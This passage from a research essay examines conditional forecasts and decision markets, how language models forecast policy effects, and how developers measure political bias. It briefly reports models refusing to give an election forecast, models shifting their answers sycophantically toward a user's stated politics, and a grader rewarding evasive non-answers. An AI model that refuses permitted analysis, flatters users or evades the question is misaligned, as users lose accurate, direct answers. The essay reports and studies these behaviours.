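The first half of the equation covers the case where the market closes early and the organiser flips coin B without knowing which kind it is. In the second half, the coin's type is revealed first, and the bet stands only if the coin always lands heads. This gives coin B a price of about 74 cents, above coin A's 60, so the organiser flips the worse coin if the market closes early. The error can be much larger than one point. Under the same rules, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would be priced at about 62 cents, and the organiser would still choose it over coin A.

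Hanson conceded that both versions give badly biased prices and that it would be a mistake to act on them naively. He explained that the bias arises because traders set a price before new information appears, and someone then uses that information to decide. He calls this decision selection bias and says that he first discussed it in a 1999 talk. His slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, already list it as a potential problem.

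Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside knowledge of the decision trade, so that prices include what they know, and to announce that a decision is coming just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can include waiting as a third option whenever a decision is possible.

In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson described traders betting on a company's share price if the board keeps the chief executive and if it fires them. If the board knows more than the traders, it tends to keep executives only when doing so is good for the company. The price given "keep" then overstates how good keeping the executive would be, and in the worst case it makes a poor executive look worth keeping. Hanson tried many other relationships between the two share prices and concluded that such reversals are rare.

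That is somewhat reassuring for a board that only wants to know which option is better. Voters deciding on a minimum wage also need to know the size of the gap, because they have to weigh 15 points of extra risk against better pay. The estimated gap can be badly wrong even when the options are ranked correctly.

Hanson's advice also assumes that whoever runs the market controls the decision, as a company board can. Legislators hear witnesses, read economic news and amend a bill for months after traders first set a price, so new information almost always arrives before the vote. Letting senators bet on the bill's effects would put some of their knowledge into the price, but it would also give them a financial stake in the result. The flaw may be minor in a well-designed futarchy, but it is serious for anyone, including an AI assistant, who reads a public conditional market about an ordinary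 bill.

### Betting on tomorrow's price

In January 2026 the writer Scott Alexander suggested another fix in *Mantic Monday*. In his example, someone might strike oil before a US election. The oil would help the economy whichever party won, and would also help the Republicans, who hold the presidency, win again.

| | No oil (75% likely) | Oil (25% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth if the Democrat wins | 5% | 10% |
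| GDP growth if the Republican wins | 2% | 7% |
| Republican's chance of winning | 50% | 90% |

The Democrat adds three points of growth in both cases. But a conditional market today would forecast 5.3% growth under the Democrat and 3.9% under the Republican, a gap of only 1.4 points, because Republican victories tend to coincide with oil.

Alexander suggests opening a second pair of markets today to forecast the first pair's prices on the eve of the election. By then everyone will know whether anyone has found oil, so those prices will differ by the true three points either way. Today's forecasts of those prices are 6.25% for the Democrat and 3.25% for the Republican, which gives the correct three-point gap.

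The method also works on the confounded minimum-wage example, where a downturn makes the bill more likely to pass and also causes job losses. By the eve of the vote, traders would know whether there was a downturn, so the prices with and without the bill would be equal. Today's forecasts of those prices would both be 29.5%, correctly indicating that the bill is harmless.

It depends on traders knowing, by the eve of the decision, everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. Alexander describes an exception, which he thinks may be minor. Voters might sense that they personally are better off before any statistics show it, and vote for the party in power, so its victory would still be evidence about the economy. The same problem would arise if legislators had seen confidential forecasts.

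### Deciding at random

Both sides agree that random decisions would work, because a randomly chosen policy would reveal nothing about the government or the times. A randomised medical trial similarly separates a drug's effect from the kind of patient who takes it. Dynomight suggested rolling a 20-sided die after the betting. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides the policy. Otherwise, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker can do anything, including follow the prices. Traders earn money only when the coin decides, so they should forecast the policy's effect.

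Hanson's version in *Decision Selection Bias* would do less harm. He would randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market had approved, because occasionally dropping a good policy is less harmful than adopting a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision being random, and they probably would. If the market approves half of all proposals, random rejections make up 2.5% of proposals and ordinary rejections 50%. Fewer than one rejection in twenty is then random, so a price conditional on rejection mostly reflects the ordinary ones.

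*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to the critics, goes further and proposes cancelling the bets 99.9% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, whether or not it causes them.) Traders won't do much research for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a payout, so the post proposes making the rewards a thousand times larger. An organiser who would have spent $10,000 to attract traders would promise $10 million instead, and could buy insurance against having to pay it for about $10,010.

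Commenters objected that traders would have to tie up large sums in bets that almost never count, when they could earn interest elsewhere. They also objected that someone could distort a price at little risk, because 999 times in 1,000 they would get their money back. The post's defenders answered that the larger rewards would draw in enough honest traders to correct the price. One commenter wanted to know the chance that Apple would win a lawsuit if it sued him, but he could not make Apple decide at random whether to sue.

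The last objection matters most for contested policy. No legislature will set the minimum wage at random, and an outside forecaster can't make it do so. The nearest substitute is a decision that is already almost random. Hanson has suggested election markets whose bets count only if the vote is very close. In a referendum on a $16 minimum wage, bets might stand only if the result fell within half a percentage point, since places where the measure narrowly passed should be similar to places where it narrowly failed. Dynomight liked the idea but noted that a close result can itself have effects, such as riots if the loser refuses to accept it.

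### Paid to mislead

The problems so far concern what a price means when traders are honest, but decision markets can also reward traders for lying. Traders profit by correcting a price, and they collect only if the decision-maker picks the option whose price they corrected, so they may gain by misleading the decision-maker into picking it. This differs from Boeken and colleagues' example, in which a lone forecaster scored better by steering people towards the more predictable action.

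*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's chance is really 70% and agrees with the market about B. If she corrects only the estimate for A, the manager still hires B and refunds the bets on A, so she earns nothing. If she also pushes the estimate for B below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert can expect a profit.

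The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analysed this problem formally. They proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can guarantee that each trader does best by forecasting honestly. Chen and colleagues extended the proof to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen.

One way to remove traders' incentive to mislead the decision-maker is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to increase the payouts for unlikely options. If an option has a 1% chance, traders' gains and losses on it are multiplied by 100. Its expected payout is then the same as if the option were certain to be chosen and paid the normal amount, so traders have no reason to influence the choice. The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that looks bad. Making this rarer requires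 larger payouts, and the organiser's maximum loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a decision-maker can avoid this problem by asking a single expert to recommend an action and paying the expert according to how well it turns out. The decision-maker then doesn't have to choose at random. This method, like the similar one from Boeken and colleagues, requires an agreed measure of a good result, which a disputed bill lacks.

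Another way is to have experts forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes. The experts then get a score whatever the decision-maker chooses. For a minimum wage, they might forecast what happens to jobs in a neighbouring state that has already raised its own, though the forecast would be useful only to the extent that the two states are similar. *Carroll Mechanisms* (January 2026) still described using such markets for real decisions as generally a hard problem.

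### The branch nobody scores

Even a forecaster with no decision-maker to mislead can slant the forecast for the less likely branch with almost no effect on their score. Suppose someone who dislikes the minimum-wage bill reports a 60% chance of job losses if it passes, when they believe the chance is 40%. The exaggeration worsens their Brier score by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average if the bill passes, and has no effect if it fails. If the bill has a 30% chance of passing, the expected penalty is 0.012. If it has a 2% chance, the expected penalty is 0.0008, which is far too small to show up in anyone's record.

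The refund likewise weakens traders' incentive to correct such errors. If the price is 60 cents and the right price is 40, a trader who bets against it gains 20 cents on average if the bill passes. With a 2% chance of passing, the expected gain is only 0.4 cents. The trader also has to put up 40 cents to cover a possible loss, and a year's interest on that at 4% is 1.6 cents. Unless the bill has at least an 8% chance of passing, the trader would do better to leave the money in a savings account than to correct the price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes this as one of the main weaknesses of conditional markets.

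Each side's boldest proposals are usually the least likely to pass, so bias in conditional forecasts about them can last longest, even on a site that is excellent at forecasting more likely events.

### Choosing the conditions

Someone also has to decide which conditions to ask about, and commercial markets mostly offer questions that attract bets. According to *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026. Alexander listed questions he thought were central to important disagreements, such as whether letting developers build more homes lowers rents, and found that many were long-term, conditional or hard to settle.

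The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a more systematic method. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Each gave a probability of extinction and then named earlier events that would change it substantially. These events form a tree, in which each one raises or lowers the probability of extinction by a stated factor.

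The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and had eight superforecasters rate them by "value of information", the average amount a question's answer would move someone's forecast, weighted by how likely each answer is. A very unlikely event therefore scores low even if it would move the forecast a lot. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that eight raters is few and that the method takes a lot of work. The ratings also record how much people expect to change their minds, and whether they do won't be known until the questions resolve.

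The measure is a good guide to what would change a forecast, but not always to what a voter should ask. A simple version is the average number of percentage points by which a question's answer would move the forecast. In the confounded minimum-wage example, the overall chance of job losses is 29.5%. Learning whether the bill passes would move it to 40% or 25%, an average shift of 6.3 points. Learning whether there is a downturn would move it to 50% or 20%, an average shift of 13 points. The downturn question scores about twice as high, though voters can't choose whether to have a downturn. The bill question scores 6.3 even though the bill has no effect on jobs. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the links in their trees don't have to be causal.

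People who disagree may also rank the questions differently. The experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, tended to favour questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI safe. The more sceptical superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. The samples were too small to establish the difference, but if it is typical, a single list of the most informative conditions will suit one side better than the other. An assistant could instead include the condition that would most change a supporter's forecast and the one that would most change an opponent's. For a minimum wage, the first might be how many employers say they would replace staff with machines, and the second how much of the extra pay workers would spend in local shops.

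## Conditional forecasts made by language models

Conditional markets need traders for every question, and few people will trade on a bill that probably won't pass. A language model can give a pair of forecasts for any bill in seconds. But such a pair can be badly misleading, as shown in an example published by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts.

### A pause that looks dangerous

In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a staff member took the role of a senior policymaker and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models. Opus 5 estimated the chance of a disaster caused mainly by AI that does more than $1 billion in damage. It put that chance at about 62% if the pause became law before the end of 2026, and at about 8% if it didn't.

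Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of becoming law, because the president favoured rapid AI development and Republicans controlled Congress. It wrote that a world in which they passed a pause within weeks was "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". The same shock would make billion-dollar damage more likely, or might itself be the disaster. Opus 5's explanation therefore doesn't support the conclusion most people would draw from its forecasts, that a pause makes a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

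Some invented numbers show how a harmless pause could produce this pair:

| | Shock (4.4% likely) | No shock (95.6% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pause becomes law | 30% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a disaster, with or without the pause | 70% | 6% |

About seven in eight futures with a pause follow a shock, compared with 3% of futures without a pause. The conditional forecasts of a disaster are 62% with a pause and 8% without, but imposing the pause would leave the chance of a disaster at 8.8%. With slightly different numbers, a pause that cut the risk by a fifth, whether or not there was a shock, would give the same two forecasts.

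FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned and blames the question. But an opponent of a pause could truthfully say that a leading AI model rates disaster far more likely if the law passes. Opus 5's explanation corrects that impression only for people who read it. Bare odds of about 9% would have avoided the conditional pair's partisan effect, because they would have implied nothing about whether a pause was wise.

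The same distortion should make any measure that governments usually adopt in an emergency, such as a bank rescue or a border closure, look like a cause of the danger it responds to. The effect should be strongest for proposals with little chance of passing, because the world would have to change most before they became law. By Opus 5's estimate, there is also a 98.5% chance that nobody will be able to check whether the 62% forecast was accurate.

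### Advice for someone about to decide

FutureSearch's remedy is a "decision forecast", which it describes as a causal forecast for a person making a choice. The user lists the options, and the software adds a standard instruction for the model to imagine being "in the room with the decision maker", who will decide soon. The model then forecasts the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, counting all the consequences, including other people's reactions.

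This should help because an adviser in the room already knows whether there has been a shock. The adviser then learns little about the state of the world from the decision, so the forecasts should differ mainly because of the decision's effects.

FutureSearch says the method needs four conditions, and that grants to charities meet them almost automatically. National legislation fails all four:

| Condition | A grant | A national law |
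|---|---|---|
| Someone specific is deciding | One grantmaker | Hundreds of legislators and a president |
| That person supplies the context | The application and the funder's plans | The user asking is rarely a legislator and doesn't know what legislators know |
| The decision is soon | This funding round | Often months away, after amendments |
| The decision is hard to undo | The money has gone | Congress can repeal a law, or pass next month what it rejected this month |

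The company acknowledges in a note that it didn't fix the AI-pause example. It also points out that a choice can have several legitimate causal forecasts. A public donation may attract other donors, while an anonymous one won't, so the forecaster needs to know which kind the user means. Likewise, a forecast for the minimum-wage bill could include or exclude the chance that neighbouring states copy it.

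The main demonstration is FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. A forum post on the same work, *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, explains that the company took 18 public funding proposals in AI safety and forecast each project's outcome if a donor gave none, some or all of the money. The baseline is realistic because other donors may still step in if this one gives nothing. But someone still has to choose which outcome to forecast, even with a single decision-maker, and the company left out proposals that didn't suit its choice, including a community space and a project to raise public awareness.

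FutureSearch offers little evidence that its causal forecasts are accurate. It says the method appears to work as well as a great human forecaster, "based on the reasoning we have observed", and points to the track record of its underlying forecaster. But that record covers ordinary forecasts, and a forecaster can be good at those and still misjudge causal effects. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) found this with models that predict sales from past data. More data improved their forecasts, but improved their estimates of a price change's effect only when past prices hadn't responded to demand. These weren't language models, but the statistical problem is the same.

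The company also has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem, since it argues in the same post that customers should buy its tool instead of asking a language model directly. It claims to have "effectively removed" the risk of mistaking a correlation for a cause, but its evidence does not support a claim that strong.

FutureSearch also sells ordinary conditional forecasts. Its guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends them when the user doesn't control the condition. One sample request is for a forecast of AI companies' revenue if export controls on computing tighten. That forecast suits an investor, who wants to know what usually accompanies tighter controls, but it would mislead a voter who wanted to know what effect the controls would have.

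The guide also says that if the two branches are nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". That is wrong if the user wants to know about causes, because confounding can hide a real effect. In the earlier example, the forecasts were 40% with a harmless minimum-wage bill and 25% without it. If the bill instead lowered the risk by 15 points, with or without a downturn, both forecasts would be 25%.

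An assistant could still borrow the idea behind decision forecasts by forecasting what would happen if the legislature passed the bill tomorrow, knowing what it knows today and with the economy as it is. That would exclude most imagined shocks, but it wouldn't remove the influence of facts that legislators know and the assistant doesn't. FutureSearch reports no test of this on legislation.

### Worlds that can run twice

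In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 language models on simulated worlds because a real law passes or fails only once. Most of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and they cite its finding from July that AI models have probably matched superforecasters on real-world questions.

The researchers run a simulation up to a chosen moment and save it. They give each model a written report on the world so far and ask it to forecast what will happen next. They then replay the world from the saved moment 1,000 times with different random numbers. If one country conquers another's city in 400 of the replays, the true probability is about 40%. A model that forecast 60% is off by 20 percentage points, a squared error of 0.04. In the real world, the researchers would see only whether the conquest happened, so they would learn much less about the accuracy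 of the forecast.

Replays also separate the two kinds of conditional forecast. To find the true P(Y|A) for a revealed fact, the researchers look only at the replays in which the fact happened to be true. To find P(Y|do(A)), they change the world at the saved moment and replay it with and without the change.

One experiment used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete, to test how language models revise a forecast after learning a new fact. Each model first gave a forecast, such as the chance that one civilisation would have more territory than another by a later turn. It then learned one fact about the intervening turns and forecast again. Most often, the fact was that a civilisation had lost three cities or that two civilisations had gone to war.

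In 185 of the 400 combinations of question and fact, the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. In those cases, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, with no consistent tendency to go too far or not far enough. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate with the fact than without it.

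| Forecast | Average squared error | Same as always missing by |
|---|---|---|
| The 24 models, after learning the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Baseline that ignores the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability without the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model beat the baseline, which took the average probability for similar questions in the other games. But the baseline had the advantage of drawing on thousands of replays that the models never saw. Most of the models' error seems to have come from their starting forecasts. The last row of the table shows that a forecaster who started with the right probability and then ignored the fact would have done far better than any model.

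The models did worst when the fact concerned the quantity they had to forecast, for example when they learned that a civilisation had lost three cities and had to forecast how many cities it would have. Their squared error rose by 0.053 in the 56 cases of this kind and fell slightly in the rest.

If this carries over to policy, users can trust a model more about which option is riskier than about how much riskier it is, and voters need to know both.

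### Interventions in a simulated epidemic

The researchers tested interventions with Starsim, a program that simulates disease. They used four simulated worlds of 5,000 people each, and the report described the first 20 days of an outbreak. The models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60 if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. The researchers imposed the vaccination themselves, so it was not evidence of how bad the outbreak was.

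All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine; a 24th skipped three questions. That baseline is easy to beat, because anyone who knows that vaccines prevent infection will lower the forecast. The scores also depend on how well a model predicts the outbreak itself, so, as Lee, Merrill and colleagues point out, they don't isolate how well it predicts the vaccine's effect. When there was no vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used nothing beyond the report.

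Errors were about three times as large at 25% vaccination coverage as at 90%, probably because near-universal vaccination stops the outbreak and leaves little to predict. Most real policies have partial effects, so the harder, low-coverage cases are more relevant.

The results don't show that models are better at causal forecasts than at other conditional forecasts, because the two tests used different worlds and different baselines. The epidemic report also stated how contagious the disease was and how well the vaccine worked. Nobody can give an assistant the equivalent figures for a minimum wage, since economists still dispute how employers respond.

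In a city-building game, every model overestimated the chance of rare events. For events with an average chance of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. A model asked about an unlikely catastrophe might therefore give forecasts that are too high both with the policy and without it.

An assistant that gives a range instead of "40%" doesn't necessarily describe its uncertainty well, because the models' ranges were unreliable too. A quantity should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but in long-range FreeCiv forecasts this happened 56% of the time. In 20-week forecasts using real data on measles in the United States between 1928 and the early 1960s, cases exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

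The study may understate what the best models can do. It used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, and the reports left out information that affected the replays, such as the FreeCiv map. But in a small check, more reasoning didn't help much. Five of the seven models tested at a higher setting improved, but all seven still did worse on one set of FreeCiv questions than a forecaster who always said 50%.

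### Do models know which way a policy works?

Researchers can't rerun a real economy to check models' answers, but they can compare those answers with published studies of past policies. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, did this with findings from leading economics and finance journals. They gave 20 models the context of each study and asked whether the policy or event had raised the outcome, lowered it, done neither or had mixed effects.

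The study concentrated on findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. One example is the minimum wage, which supporters of free markets expect to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention expect employment to hold up. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 cases, and 17 of the 20 models were more accurate when that side was the interventionist one.

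| | Correct when the result favoured intervention | Correct when it favoured markets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Average of open models | 66.1% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% |

The gap was about 20 points for healthcare but only one point for trade. It remained when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. Two open models from Alibaba already had the gap before the company trained them to follow instructions, and that training widened it. But the most recent models in the study tended to have smaller or slightly reversed gaps.

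Part of the gap may arise because the models' answers roughly matched the overall balance of the literature. About 58% of the 878 results favoured intervention, and so did about 60% of the models' answers. A model that knew nothing about any study and guessed "intervention" 60% of the time would be right in 60% of the interventionist cases and 40% of the market ones, a gap of 20 points. Lee, Yun and colleagues note that publication may favour some results over others. Whatever the cause, the models were less reliable when the evidence supported the market side, and a user couldn't have detected this from a single answer.

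Accuracy also depends on how a model is prompted. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 well-known policy studies. They were right 81% of the time when asked a plain question, and 96% of the time when told to work step by step through the causes and possible confounders. A false statement that analysts agreed the policy had no effect cut accuracy to 57%, so an assistant may repeat an assumption in the user's question as its forecast.

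The models did worst on two studies whose results contradict common expectations, although such studies weren't harder on average. In one, fines made parents collect their children from daycare later, and the models got this right 39% of the time. The other concerned laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns. The models gave the answer He counted as correct, that such laws increase violent crime, 38% of the time, though He acknowledges that researchers still debate that finding. GPT-5.2 scored 96% across all the prompts and the other three models between 68% and 80%, so these weaknesses vary greatly from model to model. The benchmark is small, and all the studies were prominent enough that they were probably in the models' training data.

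A model that predicts effects correctly may still selectively report the ones that favour one side. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) told GPT-4o mini what various economic policies were forecast to do and asked how strongly it would recommend each, from 0 to 100. A forecast of high unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, and one of greater inequality or environmental harm lowered it by about 14. Higher public debt lowered it by 9, and faster growth raised it by only 3. Four other models gave broadly similar results for a fiscal stimulus.

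These models are old, and the weights depend partly on the size of the change Chupilkin chose to describe for each outcome. But if an assistant used similar weights to decide which outcomes to mention, it would often leave out growth and debt, which opponents of public spending tend to stress. The weights don't favour either side as clearly on the minimum wage, because the bill's critics cite unemployment and its supporters cite inequality.

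### Naming a party

A model's answer could also change because the question names a politician or a party. In 2024 the head of PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that makes software for simulating economic policy, asked models to forecast the 2025 US economy if Kamala Harris won the election and if Donald Trump won. According to *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, GPT-4o forecast that output per person would be $388 higher under Harris than under Trump, and Grok forecast that it would be $802 higher. Both also predicted less poverty and cleaner air under her. Claude and Gemini refused to answer.

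The models are long out of date, and the test couldn't have established bias even when they were current. The candidates had different policies, so a fair forecaster might have expected different results under each. Trump won, so only the forecasts that assumed his victory can be compared with what happened. Refusing to answer didn't make a model neutral. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* reports that models in 2024 typically refused to predict the election when asked directly, but that researchers could infer a prediction from their answers to exit-poll questions.

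Polls allow a better check because forecasts can be compared with their results. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how many people viewed each 2024 candidate favourably. Many predicted 60% to 80% or more for Harris, when polls showed an almost even split. Errors for Trump were smaller, and their direction depended on the poll. The study suggests that the models may have had less information about Harris, so the candidate's name could have affected the predictions even if the models had no preference for the party.

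A clean test keeps a policy's wording fixed and changes only the party named as its sponsor. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They removed the persuasive preambles and asked models to vote on what each motion proposed. They then repeated the vote, attributing each motion to each party in turn.

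Support fell most consistently when the motion was attributed to a right-wing party, such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party or Spain's Vox. The drop was especially large for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party sometimes raised support, but by less and not in every model. There were exceptions, such as Llama 2, whose support rose when almost any Spanish party was named, and Mistral, whose support fell when nearly any Norwegian party was named. All the models were small or old, and they voted on motions instead of forecasting their effects.

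The user's politics can affect a model's answers more than the sponsor's. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put survey questions about policy to six models, including GPT-5. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. The share fell to between 14% and 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose to between 85% and 93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, which is a smaller change, though the share also had less room to rise.

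These were opinions, and a lean in a model's opinions doesn't necessarily carry over to its forecasts, or even from one opinion test to another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) placed 66 models left of centre on a Swiss voting questionnaire, but concluded that the measured bias depends on the test.

A party's name is sometimes relevant to a forecast. A minimum-wage bill is more likely to pass if it comes from the majority party than if the same bill comes from the minority party, so the name should change P(A). It should barely change the causal forecast, because employers would face the same $16 wage whoever had proposed it. None of these studies changed the party's name in a conditional forecast while keeping the policy the same, so they don't show how much the name would change the 40% and the 25%.

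## One contested question answered four ways

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the minimum-wage bill will cost jobs. As before, the chance of job losses is 40% if the bill passes and 25% if it fails, and the bill has a 30% chance of passing. To cover what supporters care about, add a second invented forecast. Low-paid workers have an 80% chance of earning more after inflation if the bill passes, and a 45% chance if it fails. The assistant could reply in any of these ways:

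| Form | Reply | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Bare odds | "There is about a 30% chance of job losses within two years." | 12 |
| Single conditional | "If the bill passes, there is about a 40% chance of job losses within two years." | 16 |
| Pair with two outcomes | "If the bill passes as drafted, there is about a 40% chance of job losses within two years and an 80% chance that low-paid workers earn more after inflation. If it fails, the chances are about 25% and 45%." | 39 |
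| Full reply | The pair with two outcomes, then: "The bill has about a 30% chance of passing. The gaps are estimates of what the bill itself would do, though economists disagree about jobs." | 64 |

### What each side could object to

Giving only the overall odds of 30% doesn't answer the user's question, which was about the bill, although it sounds the most direct of the four replies. Opponents of the bill can fairly say that this figure understates the bill's risk, because it mostly reflects a future in which the bill fails. Supporters can say that the user will blame the bill for the whole 30%, when the risk would be 25% without it.

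Supporters have a stronger complaint about the single conditional. It gives no baseline, so the bill seems to create the whole 40% risk. Opponents could object that, because 40% is less than even, a user might decide the bill is probably safe without learning that it raises the risk by more than half. Adding "against 25% if it fails" would take only five words, so brevity doesn't justify leaving it out.

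The choice of condition matters too. "If the bill fails, there is a 55% chance that low-paid workers will earn no more after inflation" is just as accurate, but the bill's supporters would much prefer it.

The pair with two outcomes removes these complaints, but the two sides can still argue over the threshold for each outcome. Employment has to fall by at least 1% to count as job losses, while any rise in pay counts, however small. Opponents can say that the 80% makes a benefit that may be trivial look almost certain, and supporters can say that a 1% fall in employment is too small to call "job losses". A user who weighs the 35-point gain against the 15-point risk is comparing chances without knowing how large either effect would be. The user also has to keep track of four percentages, two of them about pay, which the question didn't mention.

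In the full reply, the note about causes helps the user interpret the gaps. Opponents could fairly complain that it mentions disagreement only about jobs, which makes the harm look doubtful and the benefit look settled. The 30% chance of passing might discourage supporters from calling their senators or make opponents complacent. The reply is also more than five times as long as the bare odds.

If the assistant thought that a downturn explained the gap in job losses, a note saying so would help only users who read it. Claude Opus 5's explanation of its forecasts about an AI pause has the same limitation. The assistant should instead drop the 40% and 25% and say that the chance of job losses is about 30% with or without the bill.

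A short opening line would make the longer replies more direct, but it can also make them slanted again. "Probably not" and "Yes, it raises the risk" are both defensible summaries of the same forecasts, and each side would like only one of them. An opening line such as "The bill would raise the risk of job losses from about 25% to 40%" is just as direct and gives both numbers.

### When the user asks only for the odds

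The restaurant owner with the lease wants only the overall odds of job losses, and could fairly call a reply evasive if it gave just the two conditional forecasts.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this kind of reply avoidance, a related response that doesn't directly answer the question. In their example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model says that schools serve students aged 5 to 18. They think avoidance can be fair, but warn that it can frustrate users and introduce a subtle bias. For example, telling the user that schools currently get 30% of the budget may sound like an endorsement of that share.

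Automated graders don't always penalise evasion. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how two models graded other models' replies differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes gave good marks for even-handedness to replies that sounded helpful and neutral but only acknowledged that the issue was complex. Claude marked the same replies down. A company that used the more lenient grader to train its assistant could end up rewarding evasive answers.

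The objection that conditional forecasts are evasive is therefore right when an assistant uses them to avoid giving a number. It is much weaker when the assistant gives the number first: "About 30%. It would be nearer 40% if the minimum-wage bill passes and 25% if it fails." This answer is short, and the owner can ignore the second sentence.

"What are the odds that the bill will lead to job losses?" is a question about the bill's effect, so the assistant should answer with the pair of conditional forecasts, even though the wording resembles the owner's question. The assistant also has to be consistent. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusing political requests from only one side makes a model biased overall. An assistant would also be biased if it gave bare odds on one party's bills and only conditional forecasts on the other's.

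### Why no reply is fully neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate views are political positions too and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since the consequences of a reply are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. Models also learn from text and feedback that reflect people's biases, and because their replies vary, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply.

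The minimum-wage bill will probably fail, so a reply that changes nobody's mind leaves its opponents likely to win. But a reply designed to offset their advantage would take the supporters' side.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, since it can be a matter of degree. One approximation is to present all reasonable viewpoints, which can overload the user and make weak positions look as credible as strong ones. Another is to label a reply's biases. The pair with two outcomes resembles the first approach, and the full reply's note about economists' disagreement is similar to the second.

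Their argument shows that no conditional pair is neutral in every respect. A reply can still pass a stated test, which is what neutrality means here. But a reply can pass one test and fail another, so a company that calls its assistant neutral should say which test it means.

### How companies test their own models

OpenAI's evaluation, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, with five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looks for five faults:

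- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one legitimate perspective at the expense of others
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

OpenAI's older models scored as high as 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal prompts. Even the reference replies that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standards didn't score zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers replies to every kind of question, including recipes and computer code, so it doesn't show how often replies to political questions are biased. The evaluation leaves out behaviour tied to web search, so it wouldn't cover an assistant that looked up a betting market's odds.

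Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to requests from opposing sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. For example, a pair might request an argument for a Democratic health policy and another for a Republican one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. The main measure is even-handedness, which means that both requests get similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two measures are how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

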